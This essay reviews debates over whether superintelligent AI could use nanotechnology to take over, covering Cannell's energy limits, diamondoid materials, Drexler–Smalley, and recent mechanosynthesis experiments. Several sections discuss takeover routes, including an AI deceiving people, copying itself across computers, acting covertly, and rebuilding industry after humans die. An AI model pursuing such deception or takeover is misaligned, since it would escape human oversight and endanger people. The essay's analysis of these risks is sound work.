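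Cannell's argument is weaker for nanotechnology's other use, building better computers to make an AI more intelligent. A computer has to be built only once and may then run for years, so the heat released during construction matters much less than the heat released in use. While running, a computer also doesn't have to rearrange the outside world. Cannell therefore has to rely on practical objections, which are serious but aren't laws of physics. In his second post on foom, he says that reversible circuits are slower, larger, more complex and less tolerant of noise than ordinary ones, and that problems in keeping their parts synchronised remain unsolved. A former colleague commented under the April post that Cannell expects reversible computing to change the trade-offs eventually.

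Cannell estimated that a switch in a leading conventional chip used about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules in 2023, and that a fast, reliable switch in ordinary electronics would always need about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸. If so, the energy per switch can fall only by another factor of 2.5, though perhaps 50 times as many transistors could fit in the same area. His minimum is still nearly 700 times the Landauer limit, so it applies to this type of device, and physics permits better. Nanotechnology would need a different type of device to provide the millionfold improvement that Cannell attributes to Yudkowsky's scenario.

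### Could an AI simply use more chips?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought these efficiency limits were irrelevant. Humanity spends very little of its energy on running brains, so an AI could make up for inefficient hardware by running more of it. Habryka wrote that a superintelligence would "just make a brain the size of a factory", and that the output of a single power station would probably be enough to overpower humanity.

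Cannell replied that a one-gigawatt power station could run a million GPUs, but that in April 2023 Nvidia made fewer than 100,000 top-end GPUs a year. He thought a data centre with a million would cost over $100 billion. He expected such a data centre to support something like a GPT-5, and did not believe that even 100,000 copies of that model could easily disempower humanity. Another commenter supported him by estimating the computation needed for training. If a human-level model takes 10²⁸ operations to train, the scaling rules of the time imply that a model 10,000 times larger would take about 10³⁶, more than all the computing humanity had ever done. Smaller AIs would have made human labour obsolete well before anyone could train a brain the size of a factory.

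These are reasons to expect delay. Chip production can grow, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5 and stronger successors. Cannell also agreed that if hardware someday matches the brain's efficiency, at about 10 watts, one power station could run 100 million human-level minds. That is a thousand times as many as he expected from the GPUs of 2023, and it would not require anything more efficient than biology.

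Habryka offered to bet Cannell $1,000 at even odds that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling at least every three years for the next six years, but they never made the bet. Cannell later said he probably should have taken a narrow version of it, because Nvidia's next flagship GPU, the H100, had gone up in price about as much as in performance. He also stressed that his prediction was about transistor density, which can stall while price-performance continues to improve.

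Another commenter asked why an AI couldn't overcome any inefficiency by using more materials and energy. Cannell conceded that energy is not an especially tight constraint on early AGI, though he maintained that it is for superintelligence. He also agreed that, unless there is an easy route to nanotechnology that would yield vastly better computers, a fast takeoff depends mainly on how much software can be improved. The energy a bacterium uses has no bearing on that question, which is about software rather than physics. Cannell thinks the room for improvement is limited, because the brain's learning methods are already good and AI has progressed mainly by using more computation. In another thread he called this argument "softer and less quantitative" than his argument about hardware.

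### Takeover without diamondoid machines

Cannell said that Yudkowsky's argument is a chain, so he needed to break only its weakest link. This is fair if the chain runs from self-improving software to nanotechnology to extinction. His critics replied that an AI could take over in many ways, and that ruling out one doesn't rule out the others. One commenter had never worried about diamondoid bacteria, and instead feared an AI of only moderate intelligence that could deceive people, copy itself across many computers and accept the loss of any single copy.

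Nanotechnology would give such routes independence from human industry. A 2025 exchange under Steven Byrnes's essay *Foom & Doom 1* was about whether an AI could become independent in some other way. One commenter argued that an AI which destroyed civilisation without first automating the economy would soon lose its electricity, because unmaintained power grids fail within days or weeks. Byrnes asked the commenter to imagine that every human had died and one AI remained, as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, with a chip, a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. It could salvage more chips and panels from empty buildings and build more robots from scrap. Solar panels last about 30 years, so it would have plenty of time to work out how to make chips, perhaps by simpler and slower methods than people use now.

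The commenter had been picturing an AI that depended on the grid, and agreed that one that didn't could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though "painfully and slowly". On that view, nanotechnology would make an AI independent sooner but isn't essential. The commenter still thought the delay mattered, because people could use the extra months or years to detect a takeover or improve AI safety. Another participant expected that persuading people to let it run robot mines and factories would be easier and quicker for an AI than inventing compact self-copying machines.

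Byrnes also pointed out that a computing device can grow from plants and oxygen, since brains do. If Cannell is right that living cells are nearly the best possible replicators, an AI that mastered bioengineering would already have them to work with. Cannell calls this "weak nanotechnology", which refers to how little it improves on life, not how much damage it could do. He objected that brains grown in vats for an AI to use would take too long to train, and that speed is silicon's main advantage.

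Cannell treats engineered pathogens as a separate argument. He added a paragraph on them to the April post because people always bring them up when he criticises nanotechnology. In another thread, he agreed that a rogue AI would be more likely to use biotechnology than Drexler's machines. He thinks it would be hard to wipe out humanity with pathogens, and harder still as ordinary AI improves, but he bases this mostly on his general belief that biology is very efficient, which is weak support. As one commenter replied, natural viruses evolve to spread, and that often means keeping their hosts alive.

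He also doubts that a hostile AI would want to kill everyone early on. He considers human bodies efficient general-purpose robots, so he expects people to remain useful long after AI has taken most of the better-paid intellectual work. He thinks an AI seeking power would act covertly. Critics were not much reassured, because an AI might not care about preserving an economy, and one critic did not want to end life as "an AI's robot".

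Cannell still thinks AI could cause human extinction. If it does, he thinks it will probably do so by slowly outcompeting people economically, and that many people will die when they can no longer afford the technology that keeps them alive. An AI can wait for this because it doesn't age. Cannell puts the chance of doom at 5% to 10%, while Yudkowsky puts it above 50%. When a commenter argued that even the lower estimate would justify delaying advanced AI by a few decades, Cannell said he was "reasonably sympathetic" and that the gap between the two estimates did not obviously imply major differences in policy.

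## Would diamondoid machines be stronger than cells, and can they be built?

Cannell's argument in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* is about heat, so it would apply equally to machines made of diamond, steel or protein. He uses Drexler's name only as a label for the kind of nanotechnology Yudkowsky expects, and doesn't discuss the chemists and physicists who had been arguing over Drexler's designs for two decades. They disagreed about whether anyone could make such machines work and whether stiff, strong materials would be an advantage. Their dispute is separate from Cannell's argument, since diamondoid replicators might be possible but no more energy-efficient than bacteria, or physics might allow much more efficient replicators that nobody can make out of diamond.

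### Static cling

Yudkowsky argues for a level of machinery above biology, and he starts by asking why flesh is weaker than diamond when both contain so much carbon. A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a shape that largely determines what it does. Yudkowsky says proteins keep their shape through something like static cling, meaning van der Waals forces, the faint attractions between neighbouring molecules. If Anyone Builds It puts a carbon–carbon bond in diamond at about half an attojoule (5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules) and the forces that fold proteins at a tenth of that or much less. Structures break at their weakest points, so Yudkowsky compares flesh to steel beams joined with sticky tape. He thinks a machine with strong bonds at every joint could tear through cells.

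He argues that life is built from proteins rather than more tightly bonded materials because of how evolution searches for designs. When weak forces hold a protein in shape, a mutation often changes it slightly and leaves it working, so many small improvements are possible. Changes to a tightly bonded structure are less likely to produce anything useful. Like Charlie Steiner, he thinks evolution rarely produces designs that can't be reached through small, useful steps. His example is the freely rotating wheel, which is useless without a bearing and by his count evolved only three times.

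Freitas's design for an artificial red blood cell, a diamond or sapphire sphere a thousandth of a millimetre across, shows what stronger materials might offer. Freitas calculated that it could withstand 100,000 atmospheres of pressure, and proposed filling it to only 1,000. It would then deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells. Nobody has built one, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this exact design might not work. But Cannell's limit on the energy needed for copying wouldn't rule it out, because the sphere doesn't have to copy itself.

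### What weak bonds are good for

In 2023 the forum user titotal, a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, objected that "static cling" is an inaccurate description of protein chemistry. Every link in a protein's chain is a covalent bond, in which atoms share electrons. Even in a folded sheet of protein, about 90% of the bonds titotal counted were covalent. The rest were hydrogen bonds, which are much weaker but usually stronger than van der Waals forces. Some proteins, such as the keratin in horn, also have covalent links between different parts of the chain.

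Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the joints that fail under load, and that strong bonds elsewhere don't help if those joints are weak. A protein engineer in the discussion took a similar view, calling the static-cling description factually wrong but a good analogy for how proteins behave. The engineer expected a protein-like molecule with a covalently fixed shape to survive a wider range of temperatures and solvents. So Yudkowsky described proteins badly, but he is probably right that tougher molecules are possible.

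Stronger bonds would not necessarily make better machines. An enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, has to grip a molecule, change shape and let go, and weak bonds make this easier. titotal compared building with strong bonds alone to laying bricks in gloves covered with superglue. Because weak bonds hold a protein's folds in place, a protein that unfolds in the heat can often fold up again when it cools. Cells can also take their proteins apart and reuse the amino acids, whereas nobody knows a mild way to dismantle diamond.

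Yudkowsky said he had mostly switched from "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the older word led people to object that nobody knows how to assemble diamond mechanically. titotal answered that ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds, so the new name doesn't distinguish the proposed machines from living ones. If the machines needn't be diamondoid, the objections to diamond no longer apply, but Drexler's calculations also provide much less support for them, because those calculations are about stiff, diamond-like parts.

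### How strong is diamond in practice?

The blogger bhauth's post *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* argued that Yudkowsky had confused the strength of bonds with the strength of materials. Most solids break far below the strength their bonds would suggest, because cracks start at flaws and spread. Diamond films 6 millimetres wide snapped at tensile stresses of 230 to 410 megapascals, which makes them weaker than carbon fibre. Spider silk, in which covalent bonds line up along the thread, can be stronger than steel. For their weight, bhauth thinks large diamonds may be no stronger under tension than strong wood.

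Toughness, or resistance to cracking, is a separate property from strength. One commenter found values of about 2 MPa√m for ordinary diamond and 2 to 4 for bone, but up to 26.6 for diamond with a specially designed internal structure. A physicist in the same discussion thought the best engineered carbon composite would beat bone, tooth or silk by less than a factor of ten. That is an advantage, but much smaller than the gap in strength between a covalent bond and a van der Waals force.

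These comparisons are better evidence about bones and armour than about machines the size of bacteria. A crystal a micron across has little room for flaws, so it could come much closer to its theoretical strength, as Freitas assumed for his pressure vessel. But it's unclear how much a microscopic weapon would gain from this, since parasites already get through skin with ordinary biological materials. A commenter on bhauth's post noted a more definite advantage of strong bonds, which is that machines could work at temperatures that would ruin proteins.

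bhauth's other objection is about how anything could make diamond. Yudkowsky had suggested that enzymes might be able to, and that evolution had simply never hit on the necessary mutations. bhauth answered that each new carbon atom needs a highly reactive intermediate, which an enzyme can't stabilise. The hardest step is attaching a fourth neighbour to a carbon atom that already has three, because the usual reactions rely on temporary double bonds that such an atom can't form. A commenter who had proposed an enzymatic route conceded that this made it very hard. Bone avoids the problem because its minerals are made of ions that dissolve in water and that proteins can carry. Drexler's machines would have to avoid it too, by holding reactive parts mechanically and keeping water away.

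### Drexler, Smalley and Jones

Stiffness matters more than strength for Drexler's method. At any temperature above absolute zero, a tool jitters, and the typical size of the movement in one direction is

σ = √(kT/kₛ)

where kₛ is the tool's stiffness. At room temperature, a tool with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre moves about 0.02 nanometres, a small fraction of the 0.15 nanometres between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. A tool a hundred times floppier moves 0.2 nanometres and would often miss its target. Drexler therefore wanted dense, rigid materials. Rintamaki, in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, judged that the book's mathematics works well enough to be interesting, even if the machines would be slower or weaker than Drexler suggested, but found only a handful of relevant experiments.

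Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, raised two objections in *Scientific American* in 2001. Controlling a reaction would mean controlling every atom near it, but the manipulators are themselves made of atoms and wouldn't all fit ("fat fingers"). They would also bond to the atoms they moved and be unable to release them ("sticky fingers").

Drexler, Freitas, Merkle and others answered that their designs didn't need a separate finger for each atom. A tool would bring one reactive group to one site, and the two would react. Ribosomes already build proteins without running into either problem. In a published exchange with Drexler in 2003, Smalley replied that such a tool would be very like an enzyme. Enzymes work in water, he said, so they couldn't build the materials Drexler wanted. Drexler responded that his factories would be dry and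 would position molecules by machine instead of relying on enzymes. Smalley thought Drexler was imagining that atoms would go wherever a computer program sent them.

Ribosomes refute the fat fingers objection as a general proof that positional assembly can't work. But we can't infer from them whether dry assembly of diamond works, because it involves different chemistry and conditions. The sticky fingers objection has to be assessed separately for each reaction, since whether a tool lets go depends on which bond breaks first.

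Richard Jones, a physicist, argued for biology's methods in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* in 2004. At the nanoscale, water acts like a thick fluid, molecules constantly knock objects about, and surfaces stick together. Cells exploit these conditions, using random motion to carry molecules around and surface forces to help their parts assemble themselves. Rigid machines would have to fight the same conditions. Their tight tolerances would be hard to keep, and their surfaces might seize up. Jones didn't think Drexler's approach broke any law of physics, but he considered it the least likely route to success. Like Cannell, he would be surprised if anyone could design better organisms than evolution has, though he argued from the conditions cells work in rather than from a minimum energy.

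A participant in the discussion of *the hard limits of hard nanotech* answered the point about random motion by noting that microscopes have positioned tips with atomic precision at room temperature for decades. But those tips belong to large, stiff instruments, so it remains unclear whether a complete machine small enough to fit in a cell could do the same. Jones's warning about water also applies more to a machine in the bloodstream than to a sealed factory. By then, Drexler had said that molecular manufacturing didn't need free-living replicators.

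A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the question in 2006. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or thermodynamic efficiency that such manufacturing systems might reach, or say which research might lead to systems that greatly exceeded the efficiency of living ones. It neither accepted Drexler's calculations as a forecast nor recognised the limit that Cannell would later call a matter of physical law. The committee recommended funding experiments that could test the theory.

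### The attempt to build with diamond

Freitas and Merkle had already begun trying to turn Drexler's theory into a research programme. The Nanofactory Collaboration aimed to build a factory that could make diamondoid products. It planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, then assemble complex structures, run many tools in parallel, and finally build the factory. Its members hoped to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030.

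titotal looked into what had come of this and found that the collaboration's publications were all theoretical or computational. One simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. The pair bonded readily to the surface, but pulling the tool away took about 5 electronvolts, and the carbon tended to come away with it. With a germanium tool, the placement failed in four simulations out of five. With silicon, it failed every time. A later paper reported that the germanium tool always worked, which titotal found hard to believe. The first study also found that two tools would fuse if their tips met. These are specific versions of Smalley's sticky fingers, and the collaboration's own calculations had revealed them.

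Only one experimental group joined, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, who had criticized Drexler's ideas. Moriarty told titotal that his group spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images of its surface. When a microscope's tip loses its shape on silicon, a voltage pulse or a gentle push can restore it, but on diamond the researchers had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it and bring it back. Clean, flat diamond surfaces are also hard to prepare. The group switched to silicon and operated a tiny mechanical switch on its surface. Another team had moved selected silicon atoms by mechanical force alone in 2003, but Moriarty said in 2023 that nobody had yet used a scanning probe to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure.

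titotal guessed that factories of Drexler's kind were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research. Advocates' forecasts had been far too optimistic: in 1999 Yudkowsky had expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest. The best reply to titotal was that the rate for human scientists isn't the relevant one. A commenter asked what a million cooperating superintelligences could do in a few years, and guessed a 50% chance of some very powerful nanofactory, but only 5% that it would be diamondoid. titotal doubted that such a group would exist or cooperate, and expected slow experiments to hold it back in any case. Yet titotal was over 95% confident that some self-replicating machine more impressive than bacteria is physically possible if designers can use any material. The two disagreed mostly about AI and the speed of research, and both thought diamond an unlikely choice.

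### Vacuum, water and diamond

In an earlier 2023 post, bhauth argued that a diamond-building replicator has conflicting requirements. The reactions that add carbon to diamond need a high vacuum, because the intermediates react with almost anything. But a replicator has to take in raw materials, and some gas would leak in with them. Pumps small enough to fit in the replicator might be impossible, or might use too much energy for the machine to compete with a cell.

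Filling the machine with liquid would stop its parts from clumping together, and bhauth thinks water is by far the best liquid, but water would ruin the diamond-building reactions. The machine would also need flexible, enzyme-like parts to process food and supply energy, and these shake too much to place atoms precisely. Once a designer had added enzymes, ribosomes and water, bhauth argues, the machine would be an ordinary cell with redundant rigid arms.

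In the most useful reply, a commenter objected that bhauth had changed one feature of the cell at a time while keeping the others. A machine that ran on electricity or moving rods, for example, could send power through the wall of a vacuum chamber without letting molecules in. Wet biology could also gather material and multiply while dry machinery made a few valuable products, such as computers. The commenter thought it plausible that "grey goo" would multiply more slowly than well-adapted organisms, but didn't think this made dry nanotechnology useless.

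Nobody has shown that such a sealed chamber could work inside something the size of a bacterium. bhauth's argument is therefore a serious objection to Yudkowsky's free-living machines, but a weaker one to a factory in a laboratory with a large vacuum pump. bhauth doesn't think biology is perfect either, and the same post includes a proposed method of capturing carbon dioxide that bhauth says is more efficient than those of plants and bacteria.

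### Mechanosynthesis in 2025 and 2026

Experiments have since made part of titotal's account out of date. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, December 2025) describes a method developed by CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally examines a surface with a sharp tip. In this version, upright molecules on a surface act as the tips, and the researchers build on a flat silicon chip above them. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors, and Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* traces the experiments to their two decades of theory.

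In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the method to place pairs of carbon atoms on hydrogen-coated silicon. They first removed two hydrogen atoms to expose a reactive site. They then used a voltage to strip a protective iodine atom from one of the tool molecules, leaving its carbon pair ready to react. With the voltage off, they moved the chip towards the molecule in steps of 50 picometres until the carbon bonded to the silicon. When they pulled the chip away, the bond between the carbon and the tool broke, and the pair stayed on the silicon.

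This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team arranged nine pairs in an X and added new pairs to ones already on the surface, making four-carbon chains. Their most complex build took four transfers, each with a success rate between 84% and 97%, so all four would succeed in about 70% of attempts.

The surface affects how reliably the tool deposits carbon. In a companion experiment, described in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon, and it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. Often it pulled out a silicon atom instead. The bonds at either end of the carbon pair have almost the same strength, 5.21 and 5.18 electronvolts, so small differences decide which one breaks. When the team made a tool with carbon in place of one germanium atom and slightly shorter legs, it removed silicon in all 163 attempts. Smalley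 was right that tools stick, but chemists can partly control which atoms stick together by changing the tool's design.

None of this work built diamond, and it is all a long way from a replicator. The carbon experiments took place at 4 kelvin in an ultra-high vacuum, although the silicon-removing tool also worked at 77 kelvin. Each tool molecule delivers one pair of atoms before the researchers move to a fresh one, and a full-sized microscope does the positioning. Freitas's simplest replicator would have about 70 million atoms. An even chance of placing them all correctly, two at a time, would require an error rate of roughly one in 50 million, compared with about one in 15 for a single pair now. A practical design could tolerate or repair some errors, and Blue and colleagues did remove a few stray silicon atoms. But a replicator would also have to find its own materials and energy.

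### How much does Yudkowsky still rely on nanotechnology?

In the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that nanotechnology "isn't critical" to the book's argument. They say they deliberately chose a takeover scenario in which the AI has no general ability to build things atom by atom. They argue that humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if such technology were impossible.

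Their best guess in the supplement is still that a superintelligence could work out how to build machines like Drexler's without a long period of testing, though they allow that early smarter-than-human AIs might not be able to.

Yudkowsky has consistently held that a superintelligence would need an industry that can run without people. When a commenter in the 2023 discussion suggested that he illustrate the danger with engineered pandemics instead, he objected that a pandemic wouldn't provide such an industry. He suggested algae, which already copy themselves using sunlight and which he thought a superintelligence could repurpose to build computers.
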